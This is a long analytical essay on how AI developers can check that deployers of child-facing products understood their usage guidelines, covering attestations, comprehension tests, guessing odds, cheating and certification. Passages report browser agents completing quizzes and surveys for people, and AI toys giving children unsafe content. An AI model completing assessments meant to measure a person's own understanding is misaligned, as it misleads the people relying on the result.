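The 97% is invented, but researchers have measured how often people accept terms they have not read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. They tracked only web browsing, so they would have missed anyone who read the licence while installing the software.

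A reward for reading the terms does not help if people have to read the terms to learn about it. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* describes how the software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence promising a reward, possibly money, to people who read it and got in touch. Four months passed before a user noticed the clause and claimed $1,000.

A larger link or a pop-up would probably not get many more people to read the guidelines. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* used records of software shoppers' clicks and found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. The shoppers who did read a licence were just as likely to buy the product when its terms were one-sided. So even a log that proved the engineer had read the guidelines would not show that the guidelines had affected any decision.

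Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. An average reader would have needed 15 to 17 minutes to read its terms of service, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Ninety-three percent of the students accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

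These two percentages limit how much NameDrop could learn from an acceptance. At most 2 students in every 100 noticed the clauses. Even if both of them accepted, 91 of the 98 who missed the clauses must also have accepted, a rate of about 93%. As evidence that a student had noticed the clauses, an acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 52%. The true ratio may well be below 1, because a student who noticed the clause about the first-born child had a strong reason to decline. A developer with strict rules for children's products could have the same problem if the firms that read the rules carefully are the ones that go elsewhere.

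Shoppers and students had little at stake and were reading in their own time. A consultancy that builds for children has more to lose and may employ a lawyer, so it probably reads more of the terms than they did. But the person who opens the account may be an engineer who wants to try the model that afternoon and never mentions them to the lawyer.

Unread terms can still influence people later. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies on how people respond to contracts they entered because of a fraud. Clauses they had not read when they signed still affected them after they discovered the deception. Wilkinson-Ryan (2023) writes that most people think consenting to standard terms means less than consenting to negotiated terms, yet also regard contracts as serious moral obligations. A consultancy that finds, after a suspension,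 that it had agreed to the rule might therefore be less inclined to argue, but children will already have used the chatbot by then.

### Why a specific fact carries more

An engineer can sign "I understand the content-filter rule" without knowing what the filter does. To complete the sentence "Pupils can enter ___, and our filter checks ___" correctly, the engineer has to find out. An engineer who writes "typed text and speech" in the first blank and "typed text" in the second has shown that speech goes unchecked, perhaps without noticing. The answer "The developer's model filters everything" shows a misunderstanding that a ticked box would not have revealed.

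The answer is stronger evidence of understanding if the developer checks it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of engineers who understand the rule give a complete and true answer, as do 20% of those who do not. If the developer checks an answer and finds it complete and true, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the probability that the engineer understands the rule from 50% to 80%. A developer that files the form without checking knows only that the answer looks plausible. If 95% of those who understand and 76% of those who do not can produce a plausible answer, the ratio is 1.25 and the probability rises from 50% to only about 56%.

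Even a true answer is better evidence about the chatbot than about what the engineer understands, because the engineer may have copied it from a colleague or had a coding agent write it. But a developer that knows what the filter covers can address a gap before launch, even if the engineer doesn't understand the filter.

Some declarations sound factual but are too broad to help. Google's Designed for Families programme, a section of its app store, required app makers to declare that their apps complied with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the main US law on children's data. *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes et al., 2018) ran 5,855 of the programme's free apps on a modified version of Android, recorded what data each app sent and to whom, and found that most were potentially breaking the law.

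The main cause was third-party components, such as advertising and analytics software, that the app makers had built in. Many of these components had a setting that turned off tracking for children, but most apps either did not use it or did not pass it on correctly. Nineteen percent of the apps also collected identifiers or other personal information through components whose terms banned them from children's apps. The makers of those apps had accepted these terms and had also told Google that their apps were suitable for children. Perhaps they had not read the terms, or had read them and taken the risk.

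All the apps' makers had made the same declaration, so Google could not use it to tell the compliant apps from the others. The study doesn't show whether the requirement kept worse apps out of the programme, because the researchers did not compare these apps with similar ones whose makers had made no declaration. The word "potentially" is needed because recording an app's data traffic cannot settle whether the app broke the law.

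An app maker can sincerely believe that "this app complies with the law" without knowing most of the dozens of facts that this legal conclusion depends on. Google could instead have asked for a single fact, such as which companies the app sends the device's advertising identifier to. The maker would have had to look at the app's components to answer, and Google could have compared the answer with the app's traffic.

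### The toy bear and the tick-box

FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma cost $99 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Bacon reported in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?* (2025). PIRG published its findings about the bear, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, then told CNN on 19 November 2025 that FoloToy had withdrawn its AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit. Nine days later FoloToy announced that Kumma was back on sale "after a rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules".

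That sentence is a poor attestation. It gives no test, tester or result, so nobody outside the company could have shown it to be false. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* points out a similar gap in FoloToy's privacy claims. The company advertised "a layer of privacy and control" that it said many interactive toys lacked, but PIRG could find no fine print explaining what data the toys collected.

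FoloToy may nonetheless have done the work. Clubic's *Des peluches IA expliquent où trouver des couteaux* reports that when PIRG retested Kumma in November 2026, the bear had improved since the year before. The retest cannot show whether the improvement came from the nine-day review or from the following 12 months. A parent who bought the bear in the first week of December 2025 had only the company's word to rely on.

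Landymore, in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*, found several bears from other makers still on sale, with sellers claiming that the toys used ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. The maker of one, Poe the AI Story Bear, similarly promised "100% safe content". OpenAI did not respond when Landymore asked whether it had determined that these toys met its safety standards.

PIRG's March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, describes a sign-up test in which its researchers built simulated teddy bears. The researchers registered with the five AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc", a name that made their plans obvious. Only Anthropic asked about minors. The other four asked the researchers to tick a box confirming that they had read the fine print, according to The Defender's *‘Not for Kids’*.

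So four of the five companies relied at sign-up on customers declaring that they had read the terms, which is among the least informative attestations a customer can give. A question about minors is better because it asks for a fact the customer knows. How much it protects children depends on what the developer does after a customer answers yes, and on whether toy makers who expect trouble falsely answer no.

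Futurism reports that OpenAI told PIRG it takes action against developers who violate its policies and runs classifiers, programs that sort content automatically, to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. OpenAI had previously said that keeping children safe was the toy makers' responsibility. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to The Defender. OpenAI's reply to PIRG has some merit, because PIRG tested only the sign-up process, and a company could still catch a dangerous toy by monitoring its traffic. But if a classifier has no information that a customer's users are seven years old, it may let through a conversation that would be harmless between adults.

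A prohibition can achieve little even when it has been accepted. Google bars developers from using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed the toys used Gemini. Either the toy makers broke terms that someone had accepted, or the sellers were misleading shoppers about which model the toys used. KERO reports that in November 2026 RJ Cross of PIRG was still calling on AI companies to vet the outside developers whose toys use their models.

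Before the toy tests, the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. According to its *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, none of the six had made the changes that the think tank had recommended six months earlier. Its four priorities were ways for end users to report problems, tools for content safety, standardised transparency reports, and fuller documentation to help deployers comply. Better documentation would help only the deployers who read it. The review measured the companies against the think tank's own recommendations, and the policies have changed since.

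Shops have gone further than most AI companies in refusing to take a seller's word. According to SGS, a company that sells product testing, Amazon stopped letting toy sellers upload their own compliance documents in 2025. An approved testing company now has to send its results directly to Amazon. In December 2026 Amazon began requiring brands to get its approval before selling AI toys for children. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* explains that the policy also covers toys with a 14+ label if the seller designed or marketed them for younger children. UA.News' *Amazon tightens AI toy requirements over child safety* notes that some products aimed at children carried a label for adults, which might otherwise have let sellers avoid the new rules.

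AI developers could copy that last check. A firm has reason to tell the developer that its product is for adults but tell parents that it is for children. An employee of the developer could catch the contradiction in a few minutes by comparing the sign-up form with the product's website.

### Writing a better attestation

A useful attestation has a named signer who makes the relevant decision, and it identifies the version of the guidelines, the date and the release of the product. It consists mostly of facts that someone could find to be false, and it sets out what happens if they are. For the homework chatbot, with invented names and figures, it might read:

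> Product: homework-help chatbot, release 1.3. Guidelines: the developer's guidelines for products that serve minors, version of 14 September 2026. Date: 4 December 2026.
>
> I am Ana Ferreira, lead engineer at the consultancy. I decide whether a new feature goes live. I have checked these facts in the release that schools will use.
>
> 1. The chatbot is for pupils aged 10 to 13. A teacher creates each account, and the chatbot rejects any date of birth outside that range.
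> 2. Pupils can only type text. We built a voice feature but switched it off because our content filter does not cover speech.
> 3. The filter checks pupils' questions and the model's answers for sexual content, graphic violence and encouragement of self-harm. On 1 December we ran 400 test conversations, and the filter missed six. I attach the conversations and our fixes.
> 4. Before a pupil's first question, the chatbot displays: "I am an AI program, not a person. I can make mistakes."
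> 5. Support staff at the school-services company can switch off the age check. Their manager, Daniel Osei, told us in writing on 30 November that they will pass every request to do so to me.
> 6. Our legal officer, Ruth Lindqvist, checked what the chatbot stores about pupils against the privacy laws that apply. I attach her list of those laws and the data.
>
> I will tell the developer before we add a kind of input, change the age range or replace the filter. If I learn that anything above is wrong, I will report it within five working days.
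>
> The consultancy's director accepts on its behalf that the developer may suspend the chatbot's access if a statement is false or if we fail to report a change. If we report our own mistake, we have 14 days to correct it before a suspension, unless children are at immediate risk.

Two people sign the declaration because Ferreira, who knows what the filter does, may not have the authority to commit the company, and the director, who has that authority, may never have seen the filter. The penalty applies to the chatbot's access to the model, not to Ferreira personally, because an engineer who feared being sued might refuse to sign or might give the form to a lawyer, who would replace specific facts with phrases like "reasonable measures".

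Ferreira does not claim to have understood the guidelines, because that claim would add almost nothing. A developer could better judge her understanding by asking her a few questions about unfamiliar cases. The developer can check items 1, 2 and 4 with a test account in perhaps ten minutes. Item 3 takes longer, but the developer can start with the attached conversations. Item 5 is only Ferreira's report of what someone at another company told her, but from it the developer gets the name of a person there and learns of a switch it would not otherwise have known about.

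The date and the version matter because a true declaration can go out of date. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* reports that New York's governor signed a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, effective 90 days after the signing. If a toy maker truthfully declared in November 2026 that it could lawfully sell its bear in New York, the declaration would be wrong by the following spring. Ferreira's declaration would go out of date the day someone switched on the voice feature, so she promises to report a new kind of input before adding it.

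A developer also has to consider whether a firm could gain by lying on the form. Suppose the consultancy wants to launch with the voice feature. If it admits that the filter does not cover speech, the developer will delay the whole launch by a month, costing the consultancy €20,000. If it lies and the developer finds out, it will lose access to the model, costing it €100,000. A firm that thought only about money would lie if the chance of being caught was below 20%, because its expected loss from lying would then be less than €20,000. If the developer never checks declarations, such a firm has no reason to be honest, however severe the penalty in the contract.

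Spot checks would make a lie more likely to be caught. The developer could also reduce the cost of telling the truth by letting the consultancy launch the typed version at once and add voice when the filter is ready. If that cost fell to €5,000, even a 6% chance of being caught would make lying more expensive on average than telling the truth.

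## Testing comprehension

Ana Ferreira, the lead engineer who signed the homework chatbot's declaration, could describe its content filter accurately without knowing when the filter has to change. To find out whether she knows, the developer has to ask her about cases the declaration does not cover. Her answers are informative only if people who have misunderstood the guidelines tend to get those questions wrong.

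### Turning statements into questions

A test writer takes each testable statement and works out how someone who had misread the guidelines would decide. Trials with sample readers are a good way to find such mistakes. The writer then chooses a type of question that this person would answer differently from someone who had understood. The writer also prepares a marking key before anyone takes the test, as the FDA recommends for studies of medicine labels. Without a key, a marker who likes a test taker may find something right in whatever that person writes.

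Test writers can try the questions on a few engineers who have studied the guidelines and a few who have never seen them. If both groups do equally well on a question, common sense is enough to answer it, and the writer should drop it. The second group's pass rate is also a rough estimate of how often people pass without understanding the guidelines. It is probably too low, because someone who has skimmed the guidelines will usually do better than someone who hasn't.

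Careless wording can give an answer away. The FDA warns against asking whether it was okay for a man to stop taking a drug and see his doctor about a rash. The interviewer should instead say that the man has developed a rash and ask what he should do. This question is leading in the same way: "Ferreira held back the voice feature because the filter did not cover speech. Was she right?" An early question can also teach people the answer to a later one.

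### Four questions for the chatbot's engineer

Recall questions check whether someone knows a rule. For example, OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires customers to set up zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI does not store the traffic, before they use the API to process personal data of children under 13. Suppose the chatbot's developer has the same rule.

> Some of the pupils are under 13. What must you set up before the chatbot processes their personal data?
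>
> A. The child-safety system prompt
> B. Zero data retention
> C. A notice that the chatbot is an AI system
> D. Nothing, because the developer deletes children's data itself
> E. I don't know

The right answer is B. An engineer who picks A is confusing privacy with harmful content, and one who picks C is confusing it with disclosure. D is the most worrying, because an engineer who assumes the developer takes care of privacy may assume the same about content. The FDA recommends including "I don't know" as an option so that people can say so instead of guessing. It also advises using multiple choice sparingly, because people show more of what they understand when they have to come up with the answer themselves.

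Testing recall is worthwhile because people who don't know a rule are more likely to break it. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, describe a study in which only about 24% of people taking products with the painkiller acetaminophen knew both that it was an active ingredient and that they should not take two such products together. Diaries showed that people who lacked this knowledge were more likely to depart from the label's directions.

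However, people who know each rule may still fail to put the rules together. Catlin and Brass report that more than 90% of participants in a label study of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, understood individual facts such as the dose and what the drug treats. In a separate study that imitated real purchase and use, 209 people believed they could start taking the drug immediately, but only three of them were right on all of the label's criteria, which included age, cholesterol level, medical history and other medicines. If people had an independent 90% chance of being right on each of six criteria, about 53% would have been right on all of them, so small errors adding up cannot explain a result of about 1%. The tasks also differed. People in the label study answered questions with the label in front of them, while those in the other study had to apply it to their own health.

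A scenario question gives the engineer a situation and asks for a decision and a reason.

> A school wants to let pupils photograph their handwritten homework, starting on Monday. The model can read photographs, but the content filter checks only typed text. What do you do, and why?

Ferreira should hold the feature until the filter covers images, because a pupil can photograph anything and the developer's own safeguards may miss it. A question about the voice feature would be too easy for her, because she already dealt with it in her declaration. If she answers "Release it, the child-safety prompt is on", she is relying on the developer's safeguards. If she answers "Release it, because teachers create the accounts", she is confusing who uses the chatbot with what they might see. If she answers "Refuse, because children should never send photographs", her decision is right for Monday, but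 the same bad reason would lead her to refuse once the filter was ready, so the marker must score the reason as well as the decision.

The third type requires an explanation in the person's own words. Nurses and doctors use a similar method, called teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions they were given.

> A new colleague says our content filter wastes money because the developer already trains its model to refuse harmful requests. Reply without quoting the guidelines.

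If engineers are asked to explain why a school chatbot needs its own filter, the marking key might require two points: that the developer's safeguards can fail, and that the consultancy knows things the developer does not, such as how pupils use the chatbot. The guidelines do require a filter, but an engineer who can give no other reason for it may remove it the first time it gets in the way. Written explanations take longer to mark than ticked boxes, and fluent writers may get more credit than they deserve.

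In a performance task, the engineer does a piece of the actual work. The developer could give Ferreira a draft configuration for the chatbot and ask which settings she would change before launch. She would see the first two columns below, and the marker would see all three.

| Setting | Draft value | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils can send | Typed text and photographs | See the next row |
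| Content filter checks | Typed questions and the model's answers | If she misses the gap, she is checking settings one at a time without comparing them |
| First message | "Hi, I'm Miss Taylor! What are we working on today?" | If she leaves it, she does not see that the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI system |
| Developer keeps the traffic for | 30 days | If she leaves it, she may be able to recite the rule on data retention but does not recognise a breach |
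| Reports of disturbing answers go to | An inbox that staff read on Fridays | If she leaves it, she thinks that a way to report problems is enough, even if nobody acts in time |
| Child-safety system prompt | On | If she objects, she has read "this can fail" as advice against using it |
| Longest answer | 200 words | If she objects on safety grounds, she may be flagging everything |

The configuration has four faults. The marker should count false alarms as well as faults found, because someone who objected to every row would find all four. Of the four types of task, this one is closest to Ferreira's job, especially if a coding agent writes the configuration and she only reviews it. It takes the longest to prepare, so a developer might use it only for decisions that could seriously harm a child.

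### Pass marks and guessing

Suppose the developer sets five multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and requires four right answers. Someone who guesses every answer has a 1/4 chance on each question. The chance of getting at least four right is:

5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ = 15/1,024 + 1/1,024 = 1/64

The short quiz therefore stops almost everyone who knows nothing. People who know some of the material are harder to stop. Suppose an engineer knows 60% of it, guesses the rest, and gets questions drawn at random from a large bank. The chance of a right answer to any one question is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the chance of passing is:

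5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53

If the developer allows three attempts, with fresh questions each time, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.47³, or about 90%. A longer test with the same 80% pass mark is much harder for this engineer to pass.

| Person taking the test | 4 of 5, one attempt | 4 of 5, within three attempts | 16 of 20, one attempt | 16 of 20, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
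| Guesses everything | 1.6% | 4.6% | About 1 in 2.6 million | About 1 in 860,000 |
| Knows 60%, guesses the rest | 53% | 90% | 24% | 56% |
| Knows 90%, guesses the rest | 95% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who knows 90% of the rules is also slightly more likely to pass the longer test, because one unlucky question matters less. Someone who does not know 40% of the rules still has a 56% chance of passing within three attempts, which is high for a children's product. Raising the pass mark to 17 of 20 would reduce that chance to about 29%, while the person who knows 90% would still pass on the first attempt about 94% of the time.

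No total score, however high, guarantees that a person understood the point that matters most. Ferreira could get 19 of 20 and miss only the question about photographs. In the five-question quiz, about 14% of the passes by people who know 60% of the material would include a wrong answer to whichever question the developer considers critical. (The chance of getting that one wrong and the other four right is 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or about 7%, and 7% is 14% of 53%.)

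Critical points therefore need their own pass rule. The FDA has a similar rule for medicine labels. A study with several primary messages should normally succeed on every one, so good understanding of the dose cannot make up for poor understanding of a warning. The chatbot's developer could ask three questions about unfiltered inputs and require Ferreira to get all three right, whatever her total score. If each question had four options, someone guessing at random would get all three right 1 time in 64.

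If a test requires correct answers to all three questions about a critical rule, someone who understands the rule but has a 5% chance of a mistake on each question would fail about 14% of the time, since 0.95³ is about 0.86. A wrong answer on a critical point should lead to a short conversation before anyone treats it as a failure.

### What retakes do to a result

In many online courses, a candidate who fails sees the right answers and then takes the same quiz again. Nearly everyone passes by the second or third attempt, including people who have only copied down the answers. A pass then shows only that someone finished the course, which is little more than a page-view log would show.

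The likelihood ratio shows this loss. The first row below is the illustrative quiz from the start of the discussion, and the other two show how retakes affect it.

| Rule for retakes | Pass if they understood | Pass if they did not | Likelihood ratio of a pass | 50% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Up to three attempts, fresh questions | 99.9% | 66% | 1.5 | 60% |
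| Unlimited attempts, same questions, answers shown | About 100% | About 100% | 1 | 50% |

The second row assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody learns between them. In practice, a person with a firm misconception may fail the same way three times, which would make a pass stronger evidence than the table implies. Another person may reread the guidelines after the first attempt and come to understand them, which is the best reason to allow retakes.

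A passing score on a retake doesn't show whether someone learned the material or got lucky. The developer can make luck less likely by using new questions, requiring a wait of at least a day, and telling people which rule to reread without giving them the answer. It should also keep first-attempt scores. If most people fail once and pass the next day, the developer knows that reading the guidelines once is not enough.

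### Shared answers and stand-ins

These calculations assume that the person named on the result took the test alone. The large accounting firms have found this hard to ensure even among their own employees. KPMG Australia (2021) announced that the US audit regulator had fined it US$450,000 after an investigation into misconduct in internal tests. The firm had already made its partners and staff take a new test, increased its monitoring and released integrity training that told them sharing answers was not acceptable.

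Thomson Reuters' *US audit regulator imposes record penalty on KPMG Netherlands for exam cheating* reports that hundreds of professionals at the Dutch firm cheated. It adds that staff at KPMG in the United States had shared answers and manipulated test results, and that Ernst & Young paid a $100 million fine in 2022 over cheating on ethics exams. These people cheated even though their careers depended on their reputation for honesty, and an engineer who wants to get through a supplier's quiz quickly has less to lose.

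When employees share an answer key, more people who have not understood the training pass the test, so a pass is weaker evidence of understanding. The developer can make a key less useful by drawing questions at random from a large bank and changing the details of scenarios. It can also check for sharing by looking for employees of the same firm who give the same wrong answers.

It is harder to notice when one person takes the quiz for another. The consultancy could have its most diligent employee take it once under each colleague's name, perhaps to save time, and the developer would see only a set of accounts with good scores. If Ferreira decides what goes live and a colleague took her test, the result is good evidence only of what the colleague understood.

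### AI assistants and browser agents

Anyone can now have AI answer a comprehension test for them. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that a partner uploaded the training materials for an internal course on using AI to an AI platform, which helped answer the questions. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and required a retake. According to HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, this was one of 28 cases of AI-related misconduct that KPMG Australia identified that financial year, after introducing new monitoring tools in 2024. An AI developer cannot install monitoring tools at a consultancy, so it would probably have missed most of these cases.

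Browser agents, AI programs that click and type on websites for a user, can take a test without the user copying out the questions. The Indian Express' *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students*, a New York Times story from August 2026, describes students who give an agent commands such as "log in and complete my quiz". Agents can also watch the lecture videos, write the papers and discuss the reading with classmates. Several companies that run course platforms said they had no fail-safe way to block the agents. The story relies on interviews with instructors and does not estimate how many students do this.

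Companies also sell agents for this purpose. Futurism's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* describes one called Einstein, whose maker advertised that it would check for assignments every day and submit them while the student slept. Futurism could not confirm that it worked as advertised. The evidence that AI can do the written work is stronger. *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that a committee at the university reached that conclusion in August 2026, and a five-question quiz on a usage policy is much easier than an MIT assignment.

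The most detailed experiment, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), used a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that included a multiple-choice comprehension check. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the check correctly. In February 2026 the researchers told three browser agents to fill out the whole survey, ten times each. Perplexity's agent finished all ten, Claude's finished five and Gemini's finished none. When the agents declined, they often did so because the survey was meant to collect a real person's opinions. Agents might be more willing to complete a quiz about content filters, since it doesn't collect opinions, and they have improved since February.

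When the first page of the survey politely asked people to complete it without AI, Perplexity's agent, given the same plain instruction, finished only three of ten runs, and Claude's finished none. The agents also usually disclosed AI use when the survey asked about it. Across all completed runs, Perplexity's disclosed it in 27 of 28, and Claude's correctly named itself in 33 of 35.

None of the participants whom Xu and Malkin recruited through the research platform Prolific admitted using AI, but patterns of copying and pasting led the researchers to suspect 8% of those who took the basic survey. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which also pays people for small online tasks, they suspected 84%. The two figures differ too much for either to be applied to software firms.

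Among suspected AI users, 67% answered the comprehension check correctly, compared with 91% of other participants, even though the chatbots answered it easily. Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. An ordinary quiz may therefore still catch some careless cheats, but it is unlikely to catch anyone who leaves every question to an agent.

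Agents could make a quiz result much less informative. Suppose the illustrative quiz allows one attempt and an agent always passes it. Suppose also that 20% of people who understand the guidelines use an agent because they are busy, and 80% of people who do not understand them use one. Then 92% of the first group and 86% of the second would pass, and the likelihood ratio of a pass would fall from 3 to 1.07. A pass would raise a 50% probability of understanding to only about 52%, roughly the same as a routine signature would.

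Using AI on such a test may not always be cheating. Ferreira has AI tools at work, and she could sensibly use one to look up the rule on data retention. A developer could let her use it for recall questions and lose little. AI help would defeat the purpose of the configuration task, which has to show whether she would notice an unfiltered input herself.

### Remedies and what they miss

The quickest remedy is to copy Xu and Malkin by asking people at the start to answer without AI, and asking at the end whether they used it. This takes almost no time and may stop some agents, but it depends on honest responses from people and software. The other remedies take more time. The times below are rough guesses for one person.

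| Remedy | Cost | What it makes harder | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live interview by video | 20 minutes for the engineer, 40 for the developer's staff | Shared answer keys, and agents that work alone | A helper out of view, smart glasses, a video avatar |
| Remote supervised session | An hour, a fee and an identity check | Stand-ins, and a second window on the screen | A phone or glasses that the camera does not show |
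| Supervised session in person | Up to a day with travel, plus a room and a supervisor | Most outside help | Rehearsed answers, and what the engineer does back at work |
| Task on the person's own product | An hour each, plus time for the developer to learn the product | Memorised answers, and answers with no connection to the product | Coaching by the colleague who built it |

Since March 2026, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, has offered remotely supervised exams only in countries where it has no exam centres, because of concerns about security. Its chief executive said that cheating systems were advancing faster than safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student described a friend who had photographed the questions and given them to a chatbot. The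 Indian Express reports that smart glasses can help people cheat even in a locked-down browser, and that AI avatars can impersonate students over video.

An in-person exam is harder to cheat in, but it burdens honest candidates too. PQ Magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* quotes a student who faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam, and mentions a disabled student who wondered whether ACCA would make special provision. A would-be accountant may accept this burden for a qualification that lasts a career, but the consultancy would probably choose another developer's model rather than send Ferreira across the country for a test on a usage policy.

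Live interviews suit small groups better than large ones. If each takes 40 minutes of staff time, interviewing 10,000 engineers would take about 6,700 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. A large developer could afford that, but it would be hard to justify interviewing every customer with a hobby project. Interviews have an advantage over written tests because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. If Ferreira says she would hold the photograph feature, the interviewer can ask what would change if only teachers could send photographs. The FDA warns that interviewers can lead people towards the right answer, so interviewers need training and a script, even for follow-up questions.

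For critical points, a task on the person's own product seems to give the most assurance for the effort. The developer could ask Ferreira to share her screen, send the chatbot a harmless test phrase that the filter should block, and show where the filter catches it. Then it could ask her to find a way for a pupil to get the same phrase past the filter. She cannot memorise the answer, because no other product has quite the same filter. Even if a colleague coaches her through it, someone at the consultancy will have looked for a gap, which a false pass on a quiz would not achieve.

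A developer can also give people less reason to cheat. The Indian Express describes an online statistics class at the City University of New York in which students had to name the clearest and "muddiest" concepts in each unit and explain why. They had little to gain by pretending to understand. The chatbot's developer could ask Ferreira which rule she found hardest to apply to her product, without setting a pass mark. An honest "I wasn't sure whether photographs count as content" would be more useful to the developer than a perfect score, though she could still have an AI program write her reply.

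### When to rewrite the materials

A wrong answer can be the fault of the reader, the guidelines or the question. Suppose 40 engineers from different firms take the test and 18 get the photograph question wrong, 15 of them because they think the child-safety prompt covers images. The guidelines probably misled them, since so many made the same mistake, and the developer should reread and rewrite what they say about the prompt. If the 18 had given a dozen different reasons, or if most had also failed the easy questions, they would be more likely to have not read the guidelines properly.

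The developer can notice this with a small group. If only 10% of careful readers would normally miss a question, the chance that at least three out of four miss it is about 0.4%. That calculation assumes the four did not confer, so wrong answers from four colleagues at one consultancy would be weaker evidence than wrong answers from four strangers.

A question may be flawed if people fail it but can explain the rule correctly in conversation. The FDA says that people with low literacy may understand a label and still answer wrongly because they cannot follow the written question. The same could happen to an engineer who reads English as a second language. If such engineers fail much more often than their colleagues, simplifying the wording of the test and the guidelines is a better response than raising the pass mark.

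An AI developer has a practical reason to look for a fault in its own materials before correcting Ferreira, because fixing a misleading paragraph could help every firm that reads it rather than make just one chatbot safer.

An engineer might read a clear rule, discuss it with an interviewer, retake the test with new questions and still wrongly say that the developer's model filters everything. The developer should then not let that engineer decide what goes live. It can still work with the engineer's consultancy if someone there who passes the test makes that decision instead.

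Deciding who is at fault takes time, and the launch should wait if the mistake concerns a critical point. A violent image harms a pupil just as much if badly written guidelines caused the mistake. The developer could let the text-only version launch and ask the consultancy to keep photographs switched off until the developer has rewritten the paragraph.

### Who agrees to take the test

If a developer makes the test voluntary, the deployers who take it will tend to be those with time, an interest in safety and some confidence that they will do well. Their scores may therefore overstate how well deployers as a whole have understood the training.

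Suppose a developer invites 200 firms to each have its lead engineer tested. Forty accept, and 36 of the engineers pass. The developer could announce a 90% pass rate, but it has no results for the other 160 firms. The rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the untested engineers would have passed, to 98%, if all of them would have. Inviting 2,000 firms would not narrow this range if the same proportion accepted.

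The FDA asks companies to report how they recruited people for a label comprehension study, what share of those they screened enrolled, and why they excluded the rest. It also says that advertisements for the study should not describe the drug, and that the sample should include people with no particular interest in using it. An AI developer can likewise publish a full count, such as "36 passed, 4 failed, 160 did not take part", and leave the topic out of the invitation so that firms do not send their child-safety specialist to a test on child safety.

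To get a better estimate, the developer could randomly pick 30 of the 160 firms that did not reply and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls, a shorter test and payment for the engineer's time. If all 30 agreed and 12 passed, the estimated pass rate among the 160 would be 40%, or 64 firms. Adding the 36 volunteers who passed gives 100 out of 200, which lowers the estimate for the whole group from 90% to 50%. If only ten of the 30 agreed, the estimate could again be too high, because firms that agree to take the test may be more likely to pass it.

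Firms can introduce the same bias when they choose who takes the test. The consultancy may send Ferreira because she knows the guidelines best, even though a junior engineer releases most of the updates. The developer should therefore name the decision and ask to test whoever makes it. If several people at the firm make that decision, the developer should pick one at random.

People who know a test is coming also prepare for it. Catlin and Brass note that taking part in a study may itself push people towards following a label. Outside such studies, many people do not read the whole label, and only 48% of participants in one survey said they always read the usage instructions before taking an over-the-counter painkiller. Ferreira may study the guidelines the night before her interview and pass fairly. A second, unannounced question three months later would better show what she remembers when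 a school asks for a new feature.

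## Certification of people and firms

If Ferreira builds products on three developers' models, she may have to take three tests on mostly the same material. A school that wants to know whether she passed has to take her word for it. Certification can solve both problems. A certifying body publishes a standard, tests people or audits firms against it, and issues a credential that outsiders can look up.

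This makes up for several weaknesses of an ordinary quiz. The school can read in the published standard what Ferreira had to know. Identity checks and supervision make it harder for a colleague or an AI program to take the exam for her. An expiry date limits how long she can rely on an old result. But a pass is still weak evidence that she understands safeguards for children if the exam has no questions about them, however closely she was supervised.

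### Anthropic's exams

Anthropic began certifying people in March 2026. *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the credentials it now offers for work with its Claude models. The Associate credential is for anyone on a Claude project, technical or not, and the Developer credential is for engineers who build applications. The first of two Architect credentials is for people who design and build agent systems, and the advanced one is for people who design systems for large enterprises.

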